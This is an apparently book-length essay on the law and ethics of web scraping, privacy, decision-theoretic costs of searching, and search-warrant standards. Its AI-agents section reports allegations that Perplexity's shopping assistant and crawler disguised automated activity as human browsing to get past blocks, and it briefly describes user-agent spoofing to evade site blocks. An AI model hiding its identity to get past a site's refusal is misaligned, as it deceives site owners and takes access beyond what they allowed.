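The mildest refusal is a robots.txt file. It sits at a fixed address on the site and lists the parts that crawlers, programs that move from page to page by following links, should leave alone. Martijn Koster, who ran a website himself, had the idea in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. A short file might look like this:

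```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: ExampleAIBot
Disallow: /
```

In the first two lines, the site's operator asks crawlers in general to stay out of the members' pages. In the last two, the operator asks one crawler, which uses the name ExampleAIBot, to stay away from the whole site.

A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler from visiting a page. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, made the convention a proposed standard, *RFC 9309*. *RFC 9309* describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". So a crawler does not break in by ignoring the file, or gain permission to do what it likes with the rest of the site by obeying it. Anyone can read the file, so listing a page in it reveals where the page is, and a site that wants to keep its members'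 pages closed needs a password.

Terms of service are a contract and bind only people who agree to them. People who open an account usually have to accept the terms, but people who only read a public page may never see them, and American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a visitor had no real chance to notice. A scraper who breaks terms he agreed to may have to pay damages or obey a court order to stop, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that researchers would not violate federal computer-crime law by creating fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, even though doing so would break the sites' terms.

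A cease-and-desist letter is a demand, usually from a lawyer, that a particular scraper stop. It doesn't create a new duty by itself, but a scraper who continues after receiving one can no longer plead ignorance. It may also withdraw permission the scraper previously had.

A site can use technical blocks against scrapers by refusing connections from certain internet addresses, limiting how many pages a visitor can load in a minute, or setting a puzzle meant to stop programs. These blocks work best against scrapers that identify themselves accurately. Browsers normally send a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software, and a scraper can get past many blocks by sending an ordinary browser's string and spreading its requests over hundreds of addresses. This resembles pretexting, except that it deceives the site's owner rather than a clerk. Its legality depends largely on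 what the block protects.

Requiring a login is the strongest way for a website's owner to refuse access, because the page does not open without a password. Someone who gets past the login with a stolen password or a fake account may be committing a crime as well as breaking a contract.

### Gates up or down

The main American computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. For years courts disagreed about whether people who were allowed to use a computer broke the law by using it for a forbidden purpose.

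The Supreme Court answered this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money from a man cooperating with the FBI to look up a woman's licence plate in a police database. The FBI had made up the entry for the plate. Van Buren had permission to search the database, but only for police work. As Weintraub's *The Continuing Battle Over LinkedIn Profiles* explains, the Court concluded that he had not exceeded his authorisation, because he was entitled to access that part of the database even if his purpose was improper.

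vLex's *Data Scraping* describes the resulting test as "gates-up-or-down". Either a person may enter a computer system, or a given part of it, or he may not. If the gate is up, his reasons for going through it do not matter under the Act. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can count as a closed gate or whether only a technical barrier can.

If the woman had been real, Van Buren would have sold a stranger the means to find her, and her complaint would have been at least as strong as that of the people whose phone records HP's contractors took. The gates test does not address that complaint, because it concerns only whether someone entered a computer he was not allowed to enter. Other laws may punish a corrupt officer, but the CFAA is a law about trespass, so it was never a good guide to what people may do with information they can already reach.

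### What hiQ won and lost

The best-known scraping case is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ Labs was a small data company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers reports about their own staff. One product predicted which employees were likely to leave. An employee who improved her profile before looking for a new job might therefore have alerted her employer that she planned to leave.

On 23 May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter, and two weeks later hiQ sued. It argued that it would go out of business without the profiles and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. In August Judge Edward Chen granted the injunction and ordered LinkedIn to restore hiQ's access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order in September 2019. It read the CFAA as a law against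 something like breaking and entering, a concept that hardly applies to a page anyone can open.

LinkedIn asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. In June 2021, shortly after deciding *Van Buren*, the Court vacated the 2019 judgment and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. The appeals court reached the same result in April 2022. Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, wrote for the court that a computer hosting public web pages has "no gates to lift or lower".

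The court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA, which was enough to keep a temporary order in place. It did not decide whether hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn. People who say hiQ won, and that scraping public data is therefore legal, usually have this ruling in mind.

Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022) reports that the district court dissolved the injunction in August 2022 because hiQ no longer had an ongoing business. That autumn, Chen ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement enforceably prohibited scraping and fake profiles, and that hiQ had breached it by scraping the site and through contract workers who used false identities. Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*, calls the ruling mixed because neither side won completely. hiQ could still argue at trial that LinkedIn had lost its right to object by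 tolerating the scraping for so long.

The two companies settled in December, before the trial. Under hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), which the court approved, hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. It also agreed that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, based on hiQ's data collection and its use of fake accounts to open password-protected pages. This concession in a settlement is not a court finding that scraping public pages breaks the Act, and the 2022 appeal ruling remains good law.

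hiQ also had to delete its software and all the members' data it held. The list of what it had to destroy includes collections named "risk_report", "profile_pics" and "personhood". The members in those collections were not parties to the case and had no claim to the $500,000, though the deletion probably did more for them than a share of the money would have.

### Public posts and the Bright Data rulings

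After *hiQ*, website owners relied more on contracts, and two Californian rulings in 2024 showed the limits of that approach. Both involved Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes websites and sells what it collects. In January Judge Chen, who had also decided *hiQ*, ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had held accounts on both sites, but Meta could not show that the company had scraped them while logged in. Chen read Meta's terms as covering only what people do as users of its services, so the terms did not stop logged-out visitors from copying public pages. Meta soon dropped the rest of its case.

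In May Judge William Alsup dismissed a similar suit by X, formerly Twitter. People who post on X keep the copyright in what they write and give X only a licence to use it. Alsup thought X was trying to use state law to gain a copyright owner's power over posts it didn't own, which federal copyright law does not allow. X also complained about the burden on its servers but had not described any real damage. Alsup left open the possibility that X could try again.

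Alsup also remarked that X was happy to let others copy its users' posts as long as it got paid. A win for X would have done little for someone who deleted an embarrassing post and later found it in a commercial dataset, because X could itself have sold the post.

### Clearview AI and the law of faces

These rulings did not make every use of public pages lawful. Clearview AI, an American company, built a search engine for faces from billions of photographs it scraped from social networks and other sites. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger, and the software returns matching photographs with links to where they appeared. After *The New York Times* described the company in January 2020, several large sites sent it cease-and-desist letters. Clearview's chief executive replied that the company had a constitutional right to collect public information.

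Under the reasoning in *hiQ*, Clearview had a decent argument that opening public pages did not breach the CFAA. But the American Civil Liberties Union sued the company under a 2008 Illinois privacy law that forbids private companies to collect a person's faceprint, a mathematical description of the face, without first getting written consent. In May 2022 Clearview agreed to stop giving most private businesses in the United States access to its database, and to stop serving state and local authorities in Illinois for five years.

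European law goes further, because it treats a photograph of an identifiable person as personal data even when it is on a public page. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million for building an illegal database. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the European Union and that the regulator had no authority over it. Such fines are difficult to collect from a foreign company, which weakens the protection in practice.

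These laws give the claim to the person in the photograph. Under the Illinois statute, Clearview would have needed that person's consent even if Facebook had invited it to copy every picture on its site. That seems right, particularly since many people appear in pictures that someone else uploaded, such as a friend or a wedding photographer. Clearview's product is also a strong example of how combining public facts can wrong someone, since it links a face in the street to a name, an employer and a holiday album.

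### Amazon, Perplexity and the customer's key

A private account makes it harder to say whose permission counts, because the customer has the password but the company owns the computer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a service that let people see several social networks in one place, and it logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP addresses, but Power got round the block. The Ninth Circuit held that after the letter Power had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation, even though its users had given permission.

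AI agents have reopened that dispute. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity said Amazon was using its dominance to stifle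 competition.

In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reads the decision as saying that an agent that keeps entering accounts after the site has forbidden it may break the law, even if the user gave permission. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the appeal hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

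On 4 August the court rejected that version of events and vacated the injunction. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person", and held that the customer, whose browser communicates with Amazon, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary customers who use an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but stresses that it is narrow. The court did not say who is responsible for an agent's actions under other laws, and it noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now pursue them instead.

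Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that website owners are "best positioned" to guard the public against rogue agents (quoted in MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. LinkedIn had the most success with the same approach four years earlier.

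Amazon was also blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its store. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords and uses them from secure storage. Constantin reports that Amazon drew a comparison with food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

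The comparison is fair as far as Amazon's own interests go. A shop may reasonably want to know whether it is dealing with a person or a machine, and Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant made it harder for Amazon to make a choice it was entitled to make. Amazon's claim to be protecting its customers is weaker. A customer who turns on the assistant has accepted some risk to her own account. Amazon can warn her about that risk, but she doesn't need Amazon to object for her. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep rival agents out. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that Amazon has been testing a feature called "Buy For Me", which buys products from other companies' websites.

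People who have received presents from an Amazon customer may have a better complaint than either the customer or Amazon. The customer's account can contain their names and addresses, and they have not agreed to let an assistant send screenshots of those details to Perplexity. A rule that lets only the customer and the shop decide whether the assistant may use the account gives these people no say.

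Yet a rule that gave every site a veto would also do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, argued in the Amazon case that journalists and researchers use automated tools to study online platforms, and often depend on users who volunteer access to their accounts. If a site's objection made this a crime, a platform could block an investigation of itself by sending a letter.

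### Labels for crawlers

Disputes about disguise also arise over ordinary web pages. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare set up new websites with robots.txt files that disallowed all crawlers, then asked Perplexity's search engine about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of posing as an ordinary browser when a site blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity denied this, said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with someone else's, and argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is not crawling.

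The robots.txt standard does not settle that argument. It was written for crawlers that work through a whole site, such as those of search engines, and an assistant that opens one page for one person puts far less strain on a server. Perplexity's distinction is therefore reasonable if the owner is worried about traffic. It is less convincing if the page is a memorial to somebody's child and the family asked automated visitors to stay away.

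A robots.txt file also does not cover what may happen to a page after a crawler has copied it. A site that wants to appear in search results but does not want AI companies to train models on its text has to list each unwelcome crawler by name. Amazon did this in August 2025 for crawlers from several large AI companies, according to PPC Land. The IETF is working on a standard vocabulary for such preferences that would let a site allow search but refuse training. Really Simple Licensing, a separate proposal launched in September 2025, lets publishers state what they want to be paid. Engineers are also developing ways for bots to sign their requests cryptographically, so that a site can check who sent them instead of trusting a user-agent string.

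These signals would help honest scrapers learn what an owner wants, and signed requests would make it harder for dishonest ones to hide. But in each scheme the site or publisher states the preference, so a woman whose photograph is on her former employer's website cannot add a line to its robots.txt file.

### When a site speaks for the people on it

Website owners have legitimate interests in limiting scraping. Heavy scraping can slow a server or run up its costs, a competitor may copy a database that took years to build, and publishers want to control the articles they own. But a company that copies hotel prices from another company's site against its wishes has probably wronged only that company. The people who appear on web pages have different interests, such as keeping an illness from their employer, and site owners often cite those interests to protect their own.

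One way to tell them apart is to ask what would satisfy the owner. If a licence fee would be enough, as Alsup thought it would be for X, the owner is not objecting on its users' behalf. Another is to look at how the owner uses the same information. LinkedIn told the courts that hiQ threatened its members' privacy, noting that more than 50 million of them had switched on a setting that stops LinkedIn from announcing changes to their profiles. The appeals court was not persuaded, partly because LinkedIn sold recruiters a service that alerted them when members they were following changed their profiles.

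The court was right that LinkedIn was being inconsistent, but the members still had a good complaint. In terms of Nissenbaum's theory, the recipient of the information had changed. A recruiter who learns that a member has updated her profile may offer her a job, whereas her current boss may pass her over for promotion, so many members would welcome an alert to recruiters but dread one to their boss. LinkedIn was a poor advocate for its members, and a court deciding between two companies had little reason to look closely at their complaint.

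A website owner has a stronger claim to speak for the people on its pages when they had a say in the rule and the owner follows it too. Suppose a forum for people with bipolar disorder asks its members whether search engines should list their posts. They vote against it, so the forum adds a line to its robots.txt file, and it never sells the posts. Computer-crime law would treat the posts as open to someone who ignores that line and scrapes them. But doing so is morally much worse than scraping hotel prices in defiance of a lawyer's letter, because the scraper knows, or could easily find out, that the members had asked to be left alone.

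## Weighing the moral cost of looking against the need to know

Someone may have a good reason to scrape that forum against its members' request, such as finding out whether a new drug is making people suicidal, but the request still counts against doing so. To weigh the reason against the request, the scraper needs some idea of how valuable the information in the posts is. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, the value of information is how much it improves, on average, the decision someone makes with it.

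### What free evidence is worth

Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to represent how much the person choosing values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who maximise expected utility never do worse, in expectation, by gathering free evidence before they choose, and that they do better if the evidence might change their choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

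The proof works because, whatever the evidence is, you can still do what you would have done without it, and you will do something else only if that now looks better. So by your own judgment you do at least as well after every possible result, and therefore on average.

The theorem applies only when looking is free. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that looking isn't free if it involves anything the person choosing considers a cost, including time and missed opportunities. Wronging someone can be a cost too, so the theorem doesn't imply that people should read a partner's messages just because the phone is lying on the table. But moral costs count only if the person choosing cares about them. For a stalker who gives his victim's claims no weight, looking her up is free, and the theorem implies that he should do it. The rest of this section therefore considers the costs that a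 decent person would count, whether or not the searcher does.

Good also assumed that looking does not change the facts that the decision depends on, but checking up on people often does. A wife who discovers that her husband has hired a detective to check up on her may leave him because he did so.

Even free evidence may not always be worth having. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells you where it points only to within one place. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the number is odd, or one that pays the same if it is even. If the hand points to 53, a glance tells you only that the number is 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose, and you would lose in the same way wherever the hand pointed. You would do better not to look and not to bet. The example relies on a disputed view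 of perception, on which people cannot always tell exactly what their evidence is, but it shows that Good's theorem is less obvious than it seems.

### Confiding in a friend

In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, Buchak (2012) discusses whether to check on a friend before telling him a secret. Telling him is worth 10 if he is discreet and 0 if he is a gossip, and keeping quiet is worth 1 either way. If you are 90 percent confident that he is discreet, telling him straight away has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If you could first find out for certain, you would tell him only if he was discreet, which has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. Checking therefore raises your expected utility by at most 0.1.

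Asking a mutual acquaintance about him is probably worth nothing in practice. You would keep quiet only if your confidence in him fell below 10 percent, because above that, telling him is worth more than 1. The acquaintance would have to be right about people nearly 99 percent of the time for her word to lower your confidence that far. If she is right 80 percent of the time and calls him a gossip, you should still be about 69 percent confident in him. You would tell him anyway, having questioned his character behind his back for no benefit.

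Now suppose the secret could ruin you, so betrayal is worth minus 100. Telling him without checking then has an expected utility of 9 minus 10, or minus 1, so you would do better to keep quiet and get 1. If you find out for certain first, your expected utility is still 9.1, so checking is worth up to 8.1. Even the acquaintance who is right 80 percent of the time is now worth consulting, since her opinion raises your expected utility by about 4.5.

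Your friend's discretion is no more doubtful in the second case than in the first, so the check is valuable only because the stakes are higher. If asking around about him has a moral cost of 0.5 on the same scale, you shouldn't do it over a trivial secret, but you may have reason to do it over a ruinous one.

### Faith and the envelope

According to Buchak, people have faith in something when they take a risk on its being true and prefer to commit themselves before seeing more evidence. For example, Ann and Erin are equally confident that Dan can keep a secret, and both tell him one, but Erin asks a third party about him first. Only Ann shows faith in him. Buchak adds in *Rational Faith and Justified Belief* that such faith tends to be more rational when people have already gathered a good deal of evidence.

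A husband who has faith in his wife will not hire a private investigator, open her mail or chat to her boss to check that she worked late. Suppose he has an envelope that he knows will either clear her or suggest an affair. Opening it to decide whether to stay with her shows a lack of faith, even if she gave it to him as a test. But he can open it in public to prove her innocence to others and still have faith in her, as long as he would stay with her whatever it contained.

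Buchak doubts that the lack of faith shown by checking on people has a moral cost of its own, but takes the possibility seriously. A wife may be hurt that her husband lacks faith in her, but usually because he suspects her more than the evidence warrants, or because he doesn't value the marriage enough. These are complaints about his beliefs and values, and his lack of faith adds no further moral cost. Buchak concludes only tentatively that lacking faith might have a moral cost in itself, and says that the idea needs more support.

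Buchak's doubt doesn't apply to most of the moral cost of searching. When the wife hands over the envelope, she gives up any complaint that her husband is prying, which leaves only his lack of faith to object to. But if he opens her mail without permission, she has a complaint even if he is 90 percent sure of her and loves her dearly, because she had a right to keep the letters closed. The doubt matters more for checks that reveal nothing private, such as ringing a restaurant to confirm that she booked the table. Quanbeck argues in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* that even opening a question can wrong someone if it amounts to a lack of faith or trust that she was due. If that is right, the husband's call to the restaurant could also wrong her, though only slightly.

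Buchak puts more weight on the costs of delay and of misleading evidence. In *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (2017), she describes Mary, who must choose a business partner while her old colleague Andy is under investigation for fraud. Partnering with Andy is worth 9 if he is innocent and minus 1 if he is guilty, while partnering with Bob is worth 7 in either case. Mary is 90 percent confident that Andy is innocent, and because she knows him well, a finding of guilt would lower her confidence only to 83 percent. If Mary maximises expected utility, the investigation's report is useless to her, because Andy would still be the better choice even after a finding of guilt.

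Buchak thinks that it can also be rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. On one such weighting, choosing Andy now scores 7.1 and waiting for the report scores 7.05, even if Mary loses nothing by the delay. Waiting scores lower because a finding of guilt, though usually wrong, would lead Mary to choose Bob to avoid the risk. Any loss from the delay lowers the score for waiting further. In Buchak's model, Mary suffers that loss only if Andy is innocent, because only then has she put off a good partnership.

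### How likely guilt has to be

Moral costs often follow the same pattern, since an innocent person usually has more cause to complain about a search than a guilty one. Suppose a shop owner suspects a cashier of stealing and considers searching her locker. Let p be the probability that she is guilty. The search gains B if she is guilty and costs C if she is innocent. Its expected value is positive when

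p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which we can rearrange as

p > C / (B + C).

If B is 9 and C is 1, the owner needs to be more than 10 percent sure that the cashier is guilty. If B and C are equal, he needs to be more than 50 percent sure. At exactly 10 percent, he would on average open the lockers of nine innocent cashiers for every thief, and in the formula the nine wrongs and the one discovery would cancel out.

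B is only the difference the search makes. If the owner has already decided to replace all his staff, finding the money changes nothing, so B is zero and the search is unjustified however likely guilt is. The formula also explains a remark in *Do Your Homework!* that someone who investigates at length whether a colleague published in a leading journal may deserve blame. The answer matters very little, and the colleague may well find the investigation insulting.

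The formula is more realistic if it allows for two possibilities. First, a search may find nothing even when the suspicion is right. If it succeeds only half the time in such cases, the average gain falls from 9 to 4.5, and the threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent. Second, a search may expose other people. The locker might hold a letter from the cashier's sister, who has done nothing wrong. If exposing her does harm K whether or not the cashier is a thief, the threshold becomes (C + K) / (B + C). When K is 1, it rises from 10 to 20 percent. Searchers easily forget this harm because they are thinking about the suspect.

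### Costs that depend on being noticed

The owner may wrong an innocent cashier just by opening the locker, and if she finds out, she may also be humiliated or stop trusting him. An answer on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers reply to questions from the public, makes a similar distinction between frustrating someone's important interest and making her believe it has been frustrated.

Suppose the search itself counts for 0.4, discovery would add 3, and she has a 20 percent chance of finding out. C is then 0.4 + 0.2 × 3, or 1, and the threshold is 10 percent. If the owner makes sure she never finds out, C falls to 0.4 and the threshold to about 4 percent. So by hiding the search better, he can justify searching people he has less reason to suspect.

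This is awkward, because the cashier would hardly accept the owner's stealth as a reason to search her. If a secret search wronged nobody, as Doyle argues about the perfect voyeur, C would be zero and the slightest suspicion would justify it. Secrecy does lower the cost somewhat by sparing her distress. But it also prevents her from explaining the money in her locker or objecting to the search, so the part of the cost that doesn't depend on discovery ought to rise as the owner takes more care to hide the search.

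### Paying with someone else's claim

The formula lets the shop owner weigh his own gain against a wrong to the cashier. Nobody could object if he spent his own money on a better till, but he has no right to give up her claim to a closed locker for her. His profit from catching the tenth cashier does not help the nine innocent ones. On this objection, the searcher's gain cannot offset a wrong to another person, however carefully he calculates.

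How much this matters depends on what kind of moral reason the cashier's claim provides. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that her husband is hiding gambling debts and could confirm it by reading his messages. If the gain from looking (B) is 9 if she is right and the loss (C) is 1 if she is wrong, the expected value of looking is 8.1 minus 0.1, or 8. If his claim only has to be outweighed, she may look. If it is an absolute constraint, it forbids her to look even if he is about to lose the house. If it is a constraint that yields only when the stakes are high, a gain of 9 would not justify looking, but a gain of 900 might.

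An absolute constraint is hard to apply when people are unsure what they will find. Someone who opens an unlabelled notebook left on a train to look for an address runs a small risk of reading a stranger's diary, and banning every such risk would leave many notebooks unreturned. Treating a breach as infinitely bad would not capture the constraint either, because it would require someone to read one diary to stop two other people from each reading one, which the constraint forbids.

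A constraint that gives way when the stakes are high fits most people's judgements better. They think a wife shouldn't read her husband's messages for peace of mind, but may do so if their child is missing and he might know where the child is. It is hard to say exactly how high the stakes must be, and it is odd that a gain just below that point should count for nothing. Nobody can give the exact age at which a child may stay home alone either, yet people still know that three is too young and fifteen is usually fine.

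Anita Allen's *The Virtuous Spy* takes a position compatible with either outweighing or a constraint of this kind. It holds that spying on other adults is wrong on the face of it, but that good ends can make it permissible or even mandatory. Even then, the spy must respect the target's autonomy and interests as far as possible. So the wife whose child is missing may look for messages about where the child is, but she may not read what her husband told his doctor.

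The formula also permits too many searches when the stakes are high. If B is 999 and C is 1, the threshold is one in a thousand, and an investigator looking for a bomber could search almost anyone. Innocent households would then bear the intrusion because a bombing would be so bad, even though they had done nothing to attract suspicion. Investigators should therefore also need some evidence about the particular person, as police do when the law requires probable cause.

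### The claim to a careful inquiry

People who expect others to judge them also have an interest in being properly investigated. *Do Your Homework!* proposes only a weak right to a sufficient inquiry, which other duties can override. For example, a busy surgeon who hears gossip about a junior doctor may have a duty to spend his time on his patients instead of looking into it. The paper also says in a note that the right might conflict with privacy, because it could seem to require people to dig into what someone would prefer to keep private. It tentatively suggests that once such a matter is out in the open, others should either ignore it or make sure they are right before believing it. Ignoring it is usually better, since making sure could mean more digging.

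Enoch and Spectre deny in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* that a belief in itself can wrong anyone. But they accept that your partner may owe you a chance to explain, or more effort to gather evidence, before concluding that you are drinking again. Friends may owe each other even more patience. Matthews, in *Fit-Related Reasons to Inquire*, reports Catherine Rioux's view that exemplary friends leave a question open when the evidence points to something damaging.

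Most of what these philosophers ask for requires no intrusion. *Do Your Homework!* suggests that Maria should consider innocent explanations of the smell, such as cold medicine, and she can do that without searching anything. Careful inquiry mostly means thinking of other explanations and listening to the person's own. People who cite fairness to justify reading someone's messages often haven't tried either.

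The conflict is more serious when someone has to act. Suppose the shop owner will sack the cashier tomorrow unless he finds evidence that clears her. If she is innocent, a search of her locker could save her job, which may matter more to her than the intrusion. But the owner can't be sure of that, and the locker might hold something she would rather lose her job than show him. The claim to privacy and the claim to a fair hearing are both hers, so she should normally decide which matters more.

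### Asking, consent and narrower searches

The obvious way to let her decide is to ask her. The cashier may have an explanation, or she may offer to open the locker. If she agrees freely, she has no complaint about the intrusion and C falls close to zero, though she may still resent the suspicion. But if the owner will sack her for refusing, he can learn little from her consent about whether she minds.

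A question can also be asked in bad faith, which Prindle Institute (2023) describes as asking without a willingness to accept the answer or a desire to learn. For example, an owner might ask an employee for an explanation after already signing the letter of dismissal. Still, asking is often less hurtful than investigating in silence, and friends may resent not being asked. In an example from Matthews, Emily always asks her friend Ursula about her classes and favourite bands, and comes to resent that Ursula never asks anything back.

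A narrower search can reduce the moral cost without making the decision worse, because only some of the information from a broader search could change the decision. If the owner wants to know whether cash went missing during the cashier's shifts, he can compare the till receipts with the takings without searching her locker. If this answers the question just as well and its moral cost is only 0.1, B remains 9 and the threshold falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

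Sometimes the person deciding doesn't need to learn anything private. Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. They note that a computer could place a bet for you according to a fact you never discover. Similarly, an employer who needs to know whether a driver is fit to work can ask an occupational doctor for a yes or no. If the driver has epilepsy, the doctor learns this but tells the employer only that he shouldn't drive.

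These methods fail when a question would warn someone dangerous. A father who suspects that a carer is hitting his disabled son cannot safely ask her, because she might threaten the boy into silence. He may have to record her without her knowledge, but he can limit the recording to the hours she spends with his son and delete it if it shows no abuse.

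## Warrants, probable cause and proportionality

Police officers who want to search a home normally have to persuade a judge first, whereas the father who suspects the carer has to decide alone whether his suspicion justifies a hidden recording. The law sorts intrusions into broad kinds and fixes in advance how much evidence each kind requires. The judge applies that standard rather than calculating what this particular search would gain and whom it would hurt, as the shop owner did with the cashier's locker.

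### How an American search warrant works

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and sets conditions for issuing a warrant. Suppose a detective believes a man is keeping stolen cameras in his garage. A neighbour saw him unloading boxes the morning after the burglary, and one of the cameras has appeared for sale online with his phone number. The detective writes down these reasons, swears that they are true, and takes the statement to a magistrate who has no part in the investigation.

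A magistrate decides whether the facts in a warrant application amount to probable cause. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a ruling on phone location records, describes probable cause as a "fair probability" that the place to be searched contains evidence of a crime. Because the probability concerns the place rather than its owner, the police may search the garage of someone they don't suspect.

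The warrant must also describe the place to be searched and the things the police are looking for, a requirement called particularity. The detective may not open the man's letters, because cameras don't fit in envelopes, and once she has found all the cameras she has to stop searching. The people who wrote the amendment wanted to prevent general warrants, which had let British officials search more or less wherever they liked.

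If the police break these rules, a court may exclude what they found from the trial, along with any evidence it led them to. Exclusion removes much of the reason for breaking the rules, but it does little for an innocent householder, who has no evidence to exclude. Under a large exception dating from 1984, courts admit evidence obtained with a defective warrant if the officers reasonably relied on the warrant.

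The evidence that justifies a search has to come before the search. In 1948 the Supreme Court wrote that a search "is not to be made legal by what it turns up". If the detective had broken into the garage on a hunch and found the cameras, she would still have broken the law. By the same standard, discovering an affair doesn't justify having read a partner's messages, though people who do this often feel that it does.

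### Less evidence for smaller intrusions

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and peering in, about a dozen times in all. He thought they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down their clothes and found guns. He did not have probable cause for an arrest, but the Supreme Court upheld the pat-down because it was brief and limited to weapons. Officers may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts they can state rather than a hunch. To frisk that person, they also need reason to think he is armed.

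In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), Roland Camara had refused to let San Francisco's housing inspectors into his flat without a warrant. The Court agreed that they needed one, but allowed them to get it without evidence about his flat in particular. Inspectors can't see bad wiring from the street, so if they had needed such evidence, they could have inspected very little. The Court weighed the public's need for inspections against the intrusion and accepted general standards, such as a building's age, as grounds for a warrant. It helped that the inspectors were not looking for criminals, and that inspecting every old building does not cast suspicion on any particular person.

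So the law requires less evidence when a mistake would do less harm to an innocent person. Courts are much less willing to lower the standard because the crime is serious. The detective needs probable cause to search a garage for cameras, just as she would to search it for a murder weapon. This protects innocent households that an investigator looking for a bomber could search if the decision rested only on weighing expected harms and benefits. There is an exception for emergencies, when the police may have no time to find a judge.

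A frisk is a small intrusion mainly for people who rarely experience one. A young man whom officers stop and frisk every month on his way to work may find this worse than a single search of his locker. Most of these stops turn up nothing, so they don't lead to a trial where a judge would review them.

### Judges who put numbers on the standards

How sure do the police have to be? *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who gave a percentage for each of six legal standards. C. M. A. McCauliff had put similar questions to federal judges in a study published in 1982, with 195 taking part. Their average answers for four of the standards were:

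| Standard | Typical use | McCauliff (1982) | 2016 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief stop | 30.9% | 42.1% |
| Probable cause | Search or arrest | 45.5% | 49.7% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil verdicts | 56.0% | 54.4% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | about 90% | 90.1% |

The judges in the later survey agreed fairly well about reasonable doubt, but less about probable cause and reasonable suspicion. The standard deviation of their answers, a measure of spread, was 7 points for reasonable doubt, 16.6 for probable cause and 22.5 for reasonable suspicion. One judge could therefore uphold a stop that another would find unlawful. On average, the judges also put probable cause close to "more likely than not", which is higher than the law requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* places probable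 cause among the standards that fall below 50 percent.

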